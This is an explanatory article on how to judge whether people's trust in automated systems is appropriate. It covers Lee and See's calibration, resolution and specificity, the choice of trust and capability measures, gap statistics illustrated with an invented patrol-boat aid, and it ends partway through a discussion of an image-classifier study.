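# Calibration, resolution and specificity: how to judge whether trust in automation is appropriate

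## What calibration, resolution and specificity of trust mean

Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Examples include autopilots, satellite navigation, paper mill control systems and the conflict alarms on air traffic controllers' screens. None of these works perfectly, so users have to judge how far to trust them, often many times a day. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, consider trust appropriate when it matches what the automation can do. Users can therefore go wrong by trusting a poor system too much or a good one too little.

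Trust can fail to match a system's capability in several ways. Someone may trust a system roughly the right amount overall and still not know which of its functions to watch, or when. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses three terms to describe the match. Calibration is whether trust is at the right level, resolution is whether trust differs where capability differs, and specificity is whether trust attaches to the right function at the right time.

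### Trust, reliance and capability

Researchers have disagreed about what trust is. Some, such as the psychologist Julian Rotter in 1967, treated it as an expectation about what another person will do. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which makes it an intention. Others identified trust with the behaviour that follows from this intention, or with the vulnerable position that behaviour puts a person in. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under conditions of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or a machine. The conditions matter because someone who does not depend on a machine has no occasion to trust it.

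Reliance is the behaviour of using the automation or following its advice. Lee and See distinguished it from trust using a framework from the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this framework and reliance is a behaviour, so trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job by hand also affect the choice.

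In an early experiment, Bauhs and Cooke (1994) gave people information about the workings of an expert system, a program that offers specialist advice. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that the information helped users match their confidence to the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Measuring only whether people took the advice would have missed the improvement in calibration.

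Not all authors define trust in the same way. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, defined it by the user's willingness to act on a tool's recommendations. That is closer to an intention than an attitude, so a study that uses this definition may report a change in trust when Lee and See would say that only what people were prepared to do had changed.

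Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two kinds of inappropriate reliance, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when its performance does not justify it, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a malfunctioning navigation system in control for 24 hours and ran aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that could do the job, as some paper mill operators did with their automatic controllers.

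Capability, which trust should match, is how well the automation does a given job in given conditions. Researchers usually measure it as a rate of correct performance. Lee and See also call it trustworthiness, a somewhat broader term, because they held that people have three kinds of grounds for trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it). Only performance is easy to express as a percentage, but process and purpose also bear on capability because they help a person judge conditions for which no record exists. For example, a pilot who knows that an autopilot's designers never intended it for severe icing has a reason to be cautious in those conditions, even after a hundred successful flights in clear weather.

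### From Muir to Lee and See

According to Kelly and colleagues, experimental work on trust in machines began in Neville Moray's group at Toronto, particularly with Bonnie Muir's doctoral research. In 1987 Muir proposed a model of how people come to trust a decision aid and how their trust might be calibrated. Ingram (2023), in *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, summarises the practical side as four recommendations. The first is to help users perceive how trustworthy the machine is, by training them and making its decisions easier to interpret. The second is to adjust the standard they hold it to, by stating where its competence ends. The third is to give them more authority over which tasks it takes on, and the fourth is to find and address the particular source of any poor calibration.

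The last recommendation assumes that trust can be wrong for different reasons, and that the remedy depends on the reason, but Muir did not yet have separate names for the ways trust could be inappropriate. A 1994 follow-up added that errors soon after a system's introduction can create mistrust at a critical stage, and that distrust is hard to undo, especially when the system had earlier earned the user's confidence. In Muir's experiments, as Kelly and colleagues report, operators who said they trusted a machine chiefly meant that they expected it to do its job properly. This partly justifies comparing trust with capability.

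John Lee and Moray continued the work with a series of studies in which operators ran a simulated industrial process and could hand parts of it to automatic control. Their 1994 paper described calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and its capability, and Lee and See later adopted this sense. In the same year, Bauhs and Cooke used the term for the relation between a user's *reliance* and the system's reliability, so their definition concerned a behaviour rather than an attitude.

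Lee and Moray found that operators' use of automation depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust. Using both, they could predict when an operator would take over manual control, in some cases accounting for more than 80% of the variance. Faults in the system tended to lower trust, while operators' own accidents tended to lower their self-confidence. An operator who switches to manual control may therefore have lost trust in the automation or become better at the job, and an observer can't tell which from the switch alone.

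By the mid-1990s, researchers could say that trust was too high, too low or about right. Lee and See credit Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman and Jared Freeman's 1998 work on decision aids with adding the idea of resolution, which is how closely differences in trust follow differences in capability, whatever the general level of trust. Resolution suits decision aids well because users have to judge particular pieces of advice, some better than others, and a general verdict on the aid does not help much with that. Cohen and Parasuraman continued in this direction with de Visser and colleagues in *A design methodology for trust cue calibration in cognitive agents* (2014), which proposed displays to bring users' perception of a system's trustworthiness into line with its actual trustworthiness.

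In 1996, Muir and Moray found that distrust in one function of a simulated pump could spread to another function of the same pump, which raised the question of what exactly people were trusting. Lee and See's 2004 review combined these ideas. Mehrotra and colleagues describe it as the first conceptual model to relate calibration, resolution and capability in a definition of appropriate trust, and trace it to earlier work by Cohen and colleagues.

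### The definitions

Lee and See define **calibration** as "the correspondence between a person's trust in the automation and the automation's capabilities". Suppose a satellite navigation device picks a sensible route on nine trips out of ten. A driver who expects it to be right about nine times in ten has well-calibrated trust. A driver who is certain it is never wrong shows overtrust, which is trust that exceeds capability. One who expects it to fail half the time shows distrust, which is trust that falls short of capability.

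Lee and See use "distrust" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean only trust that is lower than the automation's capabilities warrant. By their definition, a user with very low trust in a very bad device is well calibrated. Kelly and colleagues would describe the same user as "correctly distrusting" and use "under-trusting" for trust that is too low.

Average calibration is the difference between mean trust and mean capability across all functions and situations. It is a much weaker property than a match at each level of capability, although people often call both "calibration".

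**Resolution** is "how precisely a judgment of trust differentiates levels of automation capability". When resolution is low, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. For example, someone might try three dictation programs that get 95%, 80% and 55% of sentences right, and estimate the chance of a correct sentence at 90%, 88% and 85% respectively. This person ranks the programs correctly but has barely noticed how much worse the third one is.

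A related measure, discrimination, is how well a person's confidence in individual cases separates those the system gets right from those it gets wrong. The usual statistic is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct case received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. The AUC depends only on how confidence ranks the cases, so it can be high for someone whose trust barely varies, provided the small differences are in the right direction.

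People seem to differ in how much their trust changes with the automation's capability. Lee and See cite several studies in which some participants' trust changed substantially and others' changed little. They tentatively suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust, partly because of an unexpected result from Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993). When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. This result is suggestive at most, since detecting failures is not the same as adjusting trust. Moray later argued, about a different experiment, that detection is a poor guide to complacency in any case, because even an ideal monitoring schedule will miss some faults. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a trusting disposition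 leads to misplaced trust.

**Specificity** is "the degree to which trust is associated with a particular component or aspect" of the thing trusted. Lee and See distinguish functional specificity from temporal specificity.

Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions, sub-functions and modes. A car may have a cruise control that holds its speed almost without fault and a lane-keeping function that loses the lane wherever the paint has faded. A driver with high functional specificity trusts the first and keeps both hands on the wheel when using the second. A driver with low functional specificity has a single level of trust in the car, which reflects how well the whole system performs.

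Later researchers call the two patterns component-specific trust and system-wide trust. In the first, people trust each component according to its own record. In the second, they treat several components as one unit, so one component's failures lower trust in the others. In the car, a driver with system-wide trust would switch off a working cruise control because the lane-keeping had failed.

**Temporal specificity** is the degree to which trust follows changes in capability over time and between situations. When it is high, trust reflects "moment-to-moment fluctuations in automation capability" rather than only long-term changes. Lee and See give the term two distinct meanings.

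Temporal specificity can mean that trust adjusts as the automation's record changes. Suppose the display at a bus stop has been accurate for years, but after a software update it begins to announce buses that never come. A passenger with high temporal specificity stops believing it within a few days, while another keeps waiting for the announced buses because the display was accurate for so long. This adjustment comes from experience, so it can start only after some failures have happened.

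The other meaning is adjusting trust when a change of context alters what the system can do. Satellite navigation works well on open roads and badly among tall buildings, where the signal reflects off the walls. A driver who knows this trusts the device less on entering the city centre, before it has made an error, and trusts it again on the way out, even if its overall record hasn't changed. The driver needs to know which conditions matter and notice when they arise, and a recent run of successes doesn't help with either.

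A person can adjust trust quickly after a fault without knowing when faults are likely. In Lee and Moray's model of their operators, as Kelly and colleagues describe it, trust responded to only the one or two most recent experiences. Such a person reacts quickly to a fault but may trust the automation too much or too little each time conditions change, because the last few experiences came from the old conditions. Experiments by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues on aids for identifying targets in combat suggest that this person lacks information about the conditions in which the automation is likely to err. Student operators performed better once they had that information about the aid.

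### Lee and See's figure

Lee and See put calibration and resolution on one graph. The horizontal axis is the automation's capability and the vertical axis is the person's trust. A diagonal line, rising from the corner where both are lowest, marks where trust equals capability. This is calibrated trust, which Lee and See expect to lead to appropriate use. The region above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and the region below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse.

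In the figure, resolution is the relation between a range of system capability on the horizontal axis and the range of trust a person places in those systems on the vertical axis. Resolution is poor if a wide range of capability, such as from a rather poor system to a very good one, corresponds to a narrow range of trust. A line plotting that person's trust would be nearly flat, unlike the diagonal.

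The EUROCONTROL review had included a simpler diagram a year earlier, with trust and system reliability each marked only as low or high. This gives four combinations: trust in a reliable system, distrust of an unreliable one, over-trust and under-trust. The diagram can separate too much trust from too little, but it cannot show resolution, because two levels on each axis are not enough to distinguish trust that rises a little with reliability from trust that rises a lot.

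Lee and See's figure has limits. It assumes that trust and capability share a scale, but a questionnaire score and a success rate have different units. Its label for good resolution is also stricter than the definition in the text, because it describes a range of capability as mapping onto the *same* range of trust. On a strict reading, someone whose trust follows every change in capability but is always 20 points too low would fail that test, even though this person differentiates levels of capability perfectly well. The definition in the text is better because it separates errors of level from errors of differentiation. The graph also doesn't show specificity, which concerns what each point represents, such as a whole system over a year or one function on one afternoon.

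### How the dimensions depend on one another

The figure makes calibration and resolution look like two independent properties, but they are not fully independent. Write *c* for capability and *T(c)* for a person's trust at that capability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Trust that lies on the diagonal everywhere satisfies *T(c) = c* at every level. For any two levels it follows that

*T(c₂) − T(c₁) = c₂ − c₁*

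so trust differs by exactly as much as capability does. Perfect calibration at every level therefore includes perfect resolution.

Nearly the same holds when trust is only close to the diagonal. If a person's trust is never off by more than *e*, then trust is at least *c₂ − e* at the higher level and at most *c₁ + e* at the lower level, so the two differ by at least *(c₂ − c₁) − 2e*. For example, if a system's functions range in capability from 0.50 to 0.95 and a user's trust is never off by more than 0.05, that trust must span at least 0.35 of the scale.

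Good resolution does not guarantee good calibration, because it is compatible with any amount of overtrust or distrust as long as the error is constant. For example, if trust is always 0.20 below capability, it rises exactly as fast as capability does, so its resolution is perfect, but the person distrusts every function.

Good calibration and poor resolution can thus occur together in only two circumstances. One is a narrow range of capability. If every function performs between 0.90 and 0.94, a user whose trust in each is 0.92 is never wrong by more than 0.02, and we cannot tell from the test whether this user can distinguish a good function from a bad one. The other is a pooled average, since trust that is too high for the weak functions and too low for the strong ones can average out to the right level. A claim that a group is "well calibrated" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing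 the range of capability the group encountered and whether the researchers compared trust with capability for each function or only on average.

Whether low specificity reduces resolution depends on what is being compared. A driver who has one level of trust for the whole car trusts cruise control and lane-keeping equally. If the two differ in capability, the driver's trust has poor resolution between functions. Low temporal specificity similarly reduces resolution over time, because trust stays at its long-run level while capability rises and falls. The same driver might still have good resolution between cars, trusting each make in proportion to its overall performance.

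High specificity does not guarantee good resolution. A driver may hold a separate opinion of every function in the car but rank the functions in the wrong order, or rate them all between "fairly good" and "good". Lee and See claim only that high functional and temporal specificity make it more likely that trust will match what a particular element can do at a particular time. If all the functions are equally capable and stay so, a driver who trusts the car as a whole and a driver who trusts each function on its own record will report the same levels of trust, so comparing their trust with capability cannot distinguish them.

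## Choosing what to measure as trust and as capability

To compare trust with capability, an assessor needs a numerical measure of each, and researchers have measured both in very different ways. The assessor has to decide how to measure each one and how many levels of capability users will encounter. These choices determine which dimensions the study can measure, and later analysis can't recover a dimension that the design left out.

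Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed how researchers have chosen what to measure as trust and as capability. From more than 1,000 papers, they kept 96 in which researchers assessed trust, defined or varied what the system could do, and compared the two. They excluded many papers on medical systems because the researchers had tried to raise trust regardless of what the system could do, and only two medical papers remained.

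### What can stand for trust

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI do so. The most popular is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, and 16 of 96 papers used it. Respondents rate seven statements that express trust, such as "the system is dependable", and five that express distrust.

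A questionnaire comes closest to Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude, because respondents can consider how a system works and why its designers built it, as well as how often it succeeds. A score can therefore fall for reasons unrelated to performance. Researchers also disagree about whether to reverse the five distrust items and average all twelve, or to score trust and distrust separately. Separate scores better fitted the answers of 1,485 people when Scharowski and colleagues tested the scale. The questionnaire is also long, so measuring trust in two functions under two conditions would take 48 answers from each user.

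A single question, such as "How much do you trust this system?", answered on a scale from 1 to 7 or with a slider, is short enough to repeat for every function or after every task. One question is a less dependable measure than twelve because the result depends on how each person reads it, and Scharowski and colleagues consider single items less suitable for a complex attitude. But an assessor measuring specificity may have little choice but to use one, because users will not fill in a long form each time the conditions change.

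Users can also estimate the system's reliability, for example by saying how many of the next 100 alarms will be correct. In Lee and See's framework, such an estimate is a belief, which shapes attitudes such as trust but is distinct from them. Two drivers may both expect a lane-keeping function to work 95% of the time, while one trusts it less because a mistake on a mountain road could be fatal. There is some evidence that stakes affect trust. According to Wischnewski and colleagues, Chen, Zahedi and others found that people considered a detector of fraudulent websites less trustworthy when an error would have worse consequences, although Yin and colleagues found no effect of stakes. An estimate of reliability leaves out such concerns, which is an advantage if the assessor mainly wants to know whether users understand what the system can do.

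Other researchers record only reliance, such as whether people follow advice, delegate a task or take over control. Many of them argue that behaviour is more objective than self-report. Scharowski and colleagues reply that if trust is an attitude, a study that records only behaviour has not measured it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) criticises research, some of it by vendors' employees, that equates trust in a coding assistant with how often programmers accept its suggestions. Many programmers doubt the accuracy of these assistants and use them anyway. Time pressure or a wish to save effort can lead people to accept output they don't trust. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes such cases as reliance with little or no trust.

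Agreement with advice is an even weaker sign of trust, because a person may have reached the same answer alone. Suppose that a user and an aid each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and make their errors independently. They will agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

*0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.68*

The user would agree with the aid 68% of the time without looking at its advice. Researchers can distinguish this coincidental agreement from reliance by asking for an answer before showing the advice, then recording whether the person changes it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured how appropriately people relied on AI advice, and found this procedure in 20 of them. The procedure works for decision aids but not for an autopilot, because its user has no separate answer to give.

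Raees and Papangelis also counted the measures these studies used. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and eight reported the rate of agreement. Ten reported "relative AI reliance", which covers cases where a person switches from a wrong initial answer to correct advice. Direct measures of trust were less common. Five studies used a Trust in Automation scale and four measured perceived trust in some other way.

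Wischnewski and colleagues recommend measuring both attitudes and behaviour, because the two do not always match. They describe an experiment in which Jensen, Khan and Albayram found that people thought a more human-like aid was more benevolent but did not rely on it any differently. An assessor would have reported an effect on trust from the questionnaire alone, but none from the reliance data alone.

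### Why a trust score cannot be subtracted from a success rate

Suppose a group gives an aid a mean trust rating of 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the aid succeeds 75% of the time. Whether the group trusts it too much depends on how the assessor converts the rating to a percentage. Dividing by 7 gives 77%, so the group appears to overtrust the aid by 2 points. Treating a rating of 1 as 0% and a rating of 7 as 100% gives

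*(5.4 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 0.73*

and the group now appears to distrust the aid by 2 points. If the aid answers yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time, the lowest rating might reasonably correspond to 50%. The same 5.4 then becomes 87%, which is overtrust by 12 points. Nothing in the rating itself favours one conversion over the others.

If users give higher trust ratings to the functions that work better, that pattern holds under any conversion to the capability scale that keeps the ratings in order. The assessor must assume that the two scales share a unit to conclude that trust changes by as much as capability does, and must also assume that their zero points match to conclude that trust is too high or too low.

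The most common analysis in the 96 papers requires neither assumption. Researchers compared mean trust between people who used a more reliable system and people who used a less reliable one, and treated higher trust in the more reliable system as a sign of calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this shows only that people noticed a difference. People may still overtrust the poor system or distrust the good one. The reviewers advise against using such comparisons to judge calibration. They also argue that researchers cannot compare trust and capability directly because the two lie on different underlying scales.

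Verbal labels do not solve the problem either. *How Much Trust is Enough?* (Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues, 2026) attaches verbal labels to scores on the Human-Computer Trust Scale, a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 5. In two sets of surveys, with 711 and 227 respondents, people watched a short video about police facial recognition or about paying by face, filled in the questionnaire, and chose one of seven phrases, from "I completely do not trust it" to "I trust it completely". The researchers had to merge the seven phrases into four groups before the average scores differed reliably between groups in both sets. The resulting cut-offs cannot show whether the trust is justified, because the researchers had no success rate for either system. They assumed that moderate to high trust was desirable and that complete trust might be too much.

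An estimated success rate is already in the units of capability, so it doesn't need to be converted as a seven-point rating does. Using it requires assuming that people can express their expectations as percentages, and some may choose round numbers or avoid the ends of the scale. But converting a rating requires a much stronger assumption.

Reliance is often a percentage as well, but it calls for a different comparison. Imagine a user who gets 60% of cases right alone and has an aid that gets 75% right, with no means of telling its good advice from its bad. If the user always follows the aid, 75% of the final answers will be correct. If the user follows it in a random 75% of cases, the result is

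*0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.71*

so matching the rate of reliance to the success rate makes performance worse. The assessor must compare reliance with the best policy available to the user, which depends on the user's own skill and on the costs of errors and effort. Jensen and colleagues did this in an experiment where participants looked for dangerous vehicles in images and earned credit for speed and accuracy. They worked out an ideal amount of delegation from the aid's reliability, so that delegating 18 images could count as too much and 10 as too little. Eighteen of the 96 papers measured departures from ideal reliance in this way.

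### What can stand for capability

The simplest measure of capability is overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the automation gets right. It depends on the mix of cases as well as on the automation. An alarm that is right 95% of the time by day and 65% by night has an overall accuracy of 80% if half its cases occur at night, but 92% if only a tenth do. A well-calibrated user who moves from one shift pattern to the other could therefore become miscalibrated, even though neither their trust nor the alarm's accuracy by day or by night has changed.

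Measuring accuracy separately for each function and condition avoids this problem and is essential for measuring specificity. The assessor should divide the cases wherever capability is likely to change and users can recognise the change. In driving, weather and terrain are good places to start. Helldin and colleagues, for instance, used snow, steep climbs and tight turns to make an automated car less reliable in a simulator. A division that users can't see, such as the software version, may help explain the failures but gives users no cue for adjusting their trust.

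Different types of error may also need to be counted separately. Wischnewski and colleagues report that Chen, Mishler and Hu found that false alarms lowered perceived trustworthiness more than missed threats did. Two warning systems with equal accuracy can therefore earn different levels of trust. A user deciding whether to obey an alarm also needs to know how often alarms are false, which can't be determined from overall accuracy alone.

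In most laboratory studies, the researchers set the automation's capability themselves. Outside the laboratory, an assessor has to measure it, and measuring it separately for each function and condition takes many more cases. Estimating a success rate near 75% to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 72 scored cases, so two functions, each in two conditions, would need nearly 300.

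Users rarely see enough cases to estimate an aid's success rate precisely. After 20 uses of an aid with a true success rate of 75%, a typical user will have seen between 13 and 17 successes, or 65% to 85%. Someone who expects the aid to be right 85% of the time may have learned correctly from a lucky run. The success rate each user experienced is therefore worth recording alongside the long-run rate. Comparing the user's trust with the experienced rate shows whether they learned from experience, while comparing it with the long-run rate shows whether their trust suits future use.

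Some tasks have no success rate. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, give the example of a hiker at a fork in the path who asks an AI tool for directions. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and is injured. An assessor can check which path was shorter, but whether the recommendation was good depends on what the hiker wanted and on risks that nobody could list in advance. Benk and Sokol conclude that trust calibration suits well-defined problems and that researchers have overextended it to other problems. An assessor should therefore name a job whose success someone can score, and claim calibration only for that job.

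### How many levels of capability a study needs

With only one level of capability, an assessor can find out whether trust is too high or too low, provided the two share a scale. Resolution is out of reach, because it concerns how trust differs between levels. In symbols it involves a ratio such as

*(T₂ − T₁) / (c₂ − c₁)*

where *T₁* and *T₂* are a person's trust at capabilities *c₁* and *c₂*. If the capabilities are equal, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no value. Specificity is equally out of reach when every function performs alike.

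A study that compares two levels of reliability can show whether trust differs between them. It needs at least three levels, and preferably more, to show whether trust changes steadily or only below some threshold. Chen, Mishler and colleagues gave participants systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. De Visser and colleagues had each participant use a system whose reliability fell from 100% to 67%, then 50%, then 0%.

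In the first of these designs, each person encountered one level, so the results show how average trust differed between groups but not whether any individual could tell the systems apart. In the second, each person encountered all four levels in descending order, so falling trust could partly reflect growing familiarity or fatigue. Of the 96 papers, 49 compared only different groups, 25 compared only the same people across conditions, and 22 did both. To find out which users have poor resolution, an assessor has to compare each person's trust across levels, preferably presented in varied orders.

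The reliability levels must also be far enough apart for people to notice the difference. If someone uses an 80% reliable system 20 times and a 90% reliable one 20 times, the 80% system will do at least as well as the other about a quarter of the time. Trusting the two equally would then be reasonable, given the evidence. Longer exposure or a wider gap reduces the problem.

To measure functional specificity, the assessor needs at least two functions that differ in capability, and needs to measure trust in each separately. To measure temporal specificity, the assessor needs capability to change over time or between situations, and needs to measure trust before and after each change. The smallest design that covers both functions and situations has two of each, which makes four combinations. The assessor can then tell, for example, whether a user who distrusts routing in fog distrusts routing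 in general, distrusts everything in fog, or has noticed that routing is particularly bad in fog.

### Whether trust explains anything

Some critics doubt that trust is worth measuring at all. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that their field relied on everyday psychological ideas that only look like explanations. They wrote that such ideas replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts. They also argued that these ideas cannot be proved wrong and that researchers easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover. Dekker and Hollnagel's main example was complacency, but the same reasoning applies to trust. If an investigator infers overtrust from an operator's failure to check an alarm, citing overtrust as the reason for that failure explains nothing. They proposed that researchers pay less attention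 to inferred states of mind and more to how people perform.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending trust, mental workload and situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening around them). Citing many experiments, they argued that all three can be measured through behaviour, physiology and self-report, that all three are distinct from performance, and that evidence can count against claims about them. Lee and Moray's work supports their argument because it tested such a claim. Trust and self-confidence together predicted when operators would take manual control, but operators' ratings could have turned out to be unrelated to what they did next.

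This reply works only if researchers measure trust separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. An assessor who infers trust from reliance and then uses trust to explain reliance is open to Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism.

De Winter and Eisma repeated the criticism in 2024, and Endsley and Sasangohar (2025) replied in *Human factors and ergonomics* that Parasuraman and colleagues had already refuted it. They cited Endsley's analysis of 243 studies. Of the studies that measured situation awareness objectively, 89% found that it predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. This evidence supports situation awareness but leaves open how well trust predicts what people do.

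### Whether trust calibration and appropriate reliance are the same measurement

Benk and Sokol accept that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are distinct ideas, but argue that researchers measure them in largely the same way. In a typical study, researchers vary how trustworthy an AI system is and count how often people follow it. Some report the count as calibrated trust and others as appropriate reliance. A study of this kind would have missed the improvement in calibration that Bauhs and Cooke found.

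The complaint is fair for studies that record only behaviour, but not for the whole literature. Many of the 96 papers on trust calibration included self-reports, most often combined with behavioural measures. Researchers who rely on behaviour alone can either add a measure of the attitude, as Scharowski and colleagues would require, or drop the word "trust" and report reliance case by case, as Raees and Papangelis prefer.

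Guo and colleagues (2024) defined appropriate reliance mathematically, by comparing people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who knows the value of each outcome and updates beliefs correctly. Benk and Sokol object that this works only once someone has settled what the decision is about. That restriction matters little to someone assessing an automated aid with a defined job and a measurable success rate, but it would be serious for someone studying how people use a chatbot to decide whether to change careers.

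### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a patrol boat's crew has an aid with two functions. Detection marks other vessels on a display, and routing proposes a course. The boat sails in clear weather and in fog, and the four combinations of function and weather occur equally often. An assessor has scored enough cases to know the aid's success rate in each combination. The assessor asks three users how many of the next 100 such cases the aid will get right. The success rates represent capability and the users' estimates represent trust, so both are percentages.

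| Function and condition | Success rate (%) | User A's trust (%) | User B's trust (%) | User C's trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, clear | 95 | 75 | 85 | 85 |
| Detection, fog | 75 | 75 | 65 | 85 |
| Routing, clear | 85 | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Routing, fog | 45 | 75 | 35 | 65 |

User A trusts the aid equally in everything it does. User B underestimates it by 10 points in every row but knows where it is strong and weak. User C knows that detection works better than routing but doesn't account for fog.

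The aid succeeds 75% of the time overall. If the assessor had asked one question about the aid as a whole, and each user had answered with the average of their four estimates, A and C would both have said 75% and B 65%. The assessor would have concluded that B was the user with a problem, even though only B trusts the aid less in fog.

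## Measuring calibration

An assessor measures calibration by subtracting capability from trust. In the patrol boat example, this gives four differences for each user, one for each combination of function and weather. The assessor can combine them in several ways, and the choice affects which user appears worst calibrated.

### Computing the gap

If *T* is a user's trust in one combination and *c* is the aid's capability there, the gap is

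*g = T − c*

A positive gap is overtrust and a negative gap is distrust. User A expects detection in clear weather to succeed 75% of the time, but it succeeds 95% of the time, so the gap is −20 points.

| Function and condition | Success rate (%) | User A's gap | User B's gap | User C's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, fog | 45 | +30 | −10 | +20 |
| Detection, fog | 75 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Routing, clear | 85 | −10 | −10 | −20 |
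| Detection, clear | 95 | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| **Signed gap (mean)** | | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| **Mean absolute gap** | | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| **Mean squared gap** | | 350 | 100 | 250 |

The **signed gap** is the mean of the four differences, which equals mean trust minus mean capability. It measures average calibration. For user A it is

*(30 + 0 − 10 − 20) / 4 = 0*

The signed gap shows whether a person or group generally trusts too much or too little, which is useful to know after a sales campaign or a well-publicised accident. It is misleading when overtrust in one situation cancels distrust in another. User A overestimates routing in fog by 30 points, the largest error in the table, but has a signed gap of zero.

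Like overall accuracy, the signed gap changes with the mix of conditions. If the boat met fog only a tenth of the time, A and C would both have a signed gap of −12 and would seem to distrust the aid more than B does.

The **mean absolute gap** ignores the signs, so errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. For user A it is

*(30 + 0 + 10 + 20) / 4 = 15*

The mean absolute gap shows how far a user's trust typically is from the automation's capability, and by this measure B is the best calibrated of the three. But it doesn't show whether trust is too low or too high, so an assessor who knew only that B's gap was 10 could not tell whether to reassure B or warn B.

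Careless or imprecise answers also increase the absolute gap. Suppose a user's estimates are right on average but scatter around the true rates with a standard deviation of 10 points. As the user gives more answers, the signed gap will tend towards zero, while the mean absolute gap will settle at about 8 points. A small absolute gap may therefore only show that the user found it hard to express an expectation as a percentage.

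The **mean squared gap** squares each difference before averaging, which gives large errors more weight. Users A and C have the same mean absolute gap, but A's mean squared gap is larger because A makes the 30-point error. The measure suits work where one serious misjudgement does more harm than several slight ones. Because the result is in squared points, assessors usually take the square root, which is 18.7 for A, 10 for B and 15.8 for C. Statisticians can also split the squared gap into parts, which helps distinguish poor calibration from poor resolution.

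The **gap at each level of capability** is not averaged across levels. User A's gap falls from +30 where the aid's success rate is 45% to −20 where it is 95%, so A overtrusts the aid when it is least capable and distrusts it when it is most capable. User B's gap is −10 at every level. An assessor can see from these figures that B should raise every estimate by the same amount and that A should not.

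This last measure needs enough cases at every level, and it can still miss errors if two functions share a level. Someone who overtrusts one function by 20 points and undertrusts the other by 20 would show no gap at that level.

Averaging across people causes a similar problem. The three users' mean trust in detection in fog is 75%, the same as the success rate, although only A reported that level. The mean absolute gap is 10 points if we average the users' trust in each row before calculating the gaps, but 13.3 points if we calculate each person's gaps first. The second figure is the right one for judging how well individuals are calibrated, because each person will use the aid according to their own trust.

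### Calibration without a measure of capability

All these indices treat calibration as a difference between trust and capability, as does Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll's *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (2024). But some studies assess calibration without measuring the system. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* had no performance data, so it asked users to judge whether their trust matched the system's performance. It calls this self-assessed calibration and accepts that a direct assessment would need independent evidence.

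Asking people whether their trust is appropriate cannot replace measuring the gap between their trust and the system's reliability. People who overtrust a system generally believe that their trust is justified, or they would lower it. User A might sincerely say that 75% is about right for everything the aid does.

*Trust in automated vehicles* defends a different approach, in which an assessor judges the balance between trust and capability without trying to quantify it. In one example, a driver who expects the car to hand back control soon and gets ready to take over has well-calibrated trust. This readiness matters, and a percentage would not capture it. However, two assessors may disagree about whether a driver was ready enough, and neither could say how large the error was. Such judgement is a useful supplement to the measured gap between trust and capability when a success rate exists,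 and may be the only option when none does.

### Which success rate to subtract

Even with good data on performance, an assessor has to decide which success rate to compare with trust. Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, asked 74 people to check a classifier's labels for 160 images. The researchers chose the images so that exactly half the labels were right, and they cropped and blurred half the images to make the labels harder to judge. After each image, participants rated the label's accuracy and their trust in the classifier on sliders from 0 to 100%, then kept or replaced the label.

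| Label and image | Mean trust (%) | Judged accuracy of label (%) | Labels accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear | 72 | 92 | 87 |
| Correct, unclear | 51 | 59 | 60 |
| Incorrect, unclear | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Incorrect, clear | 24 | 10 | 7 |

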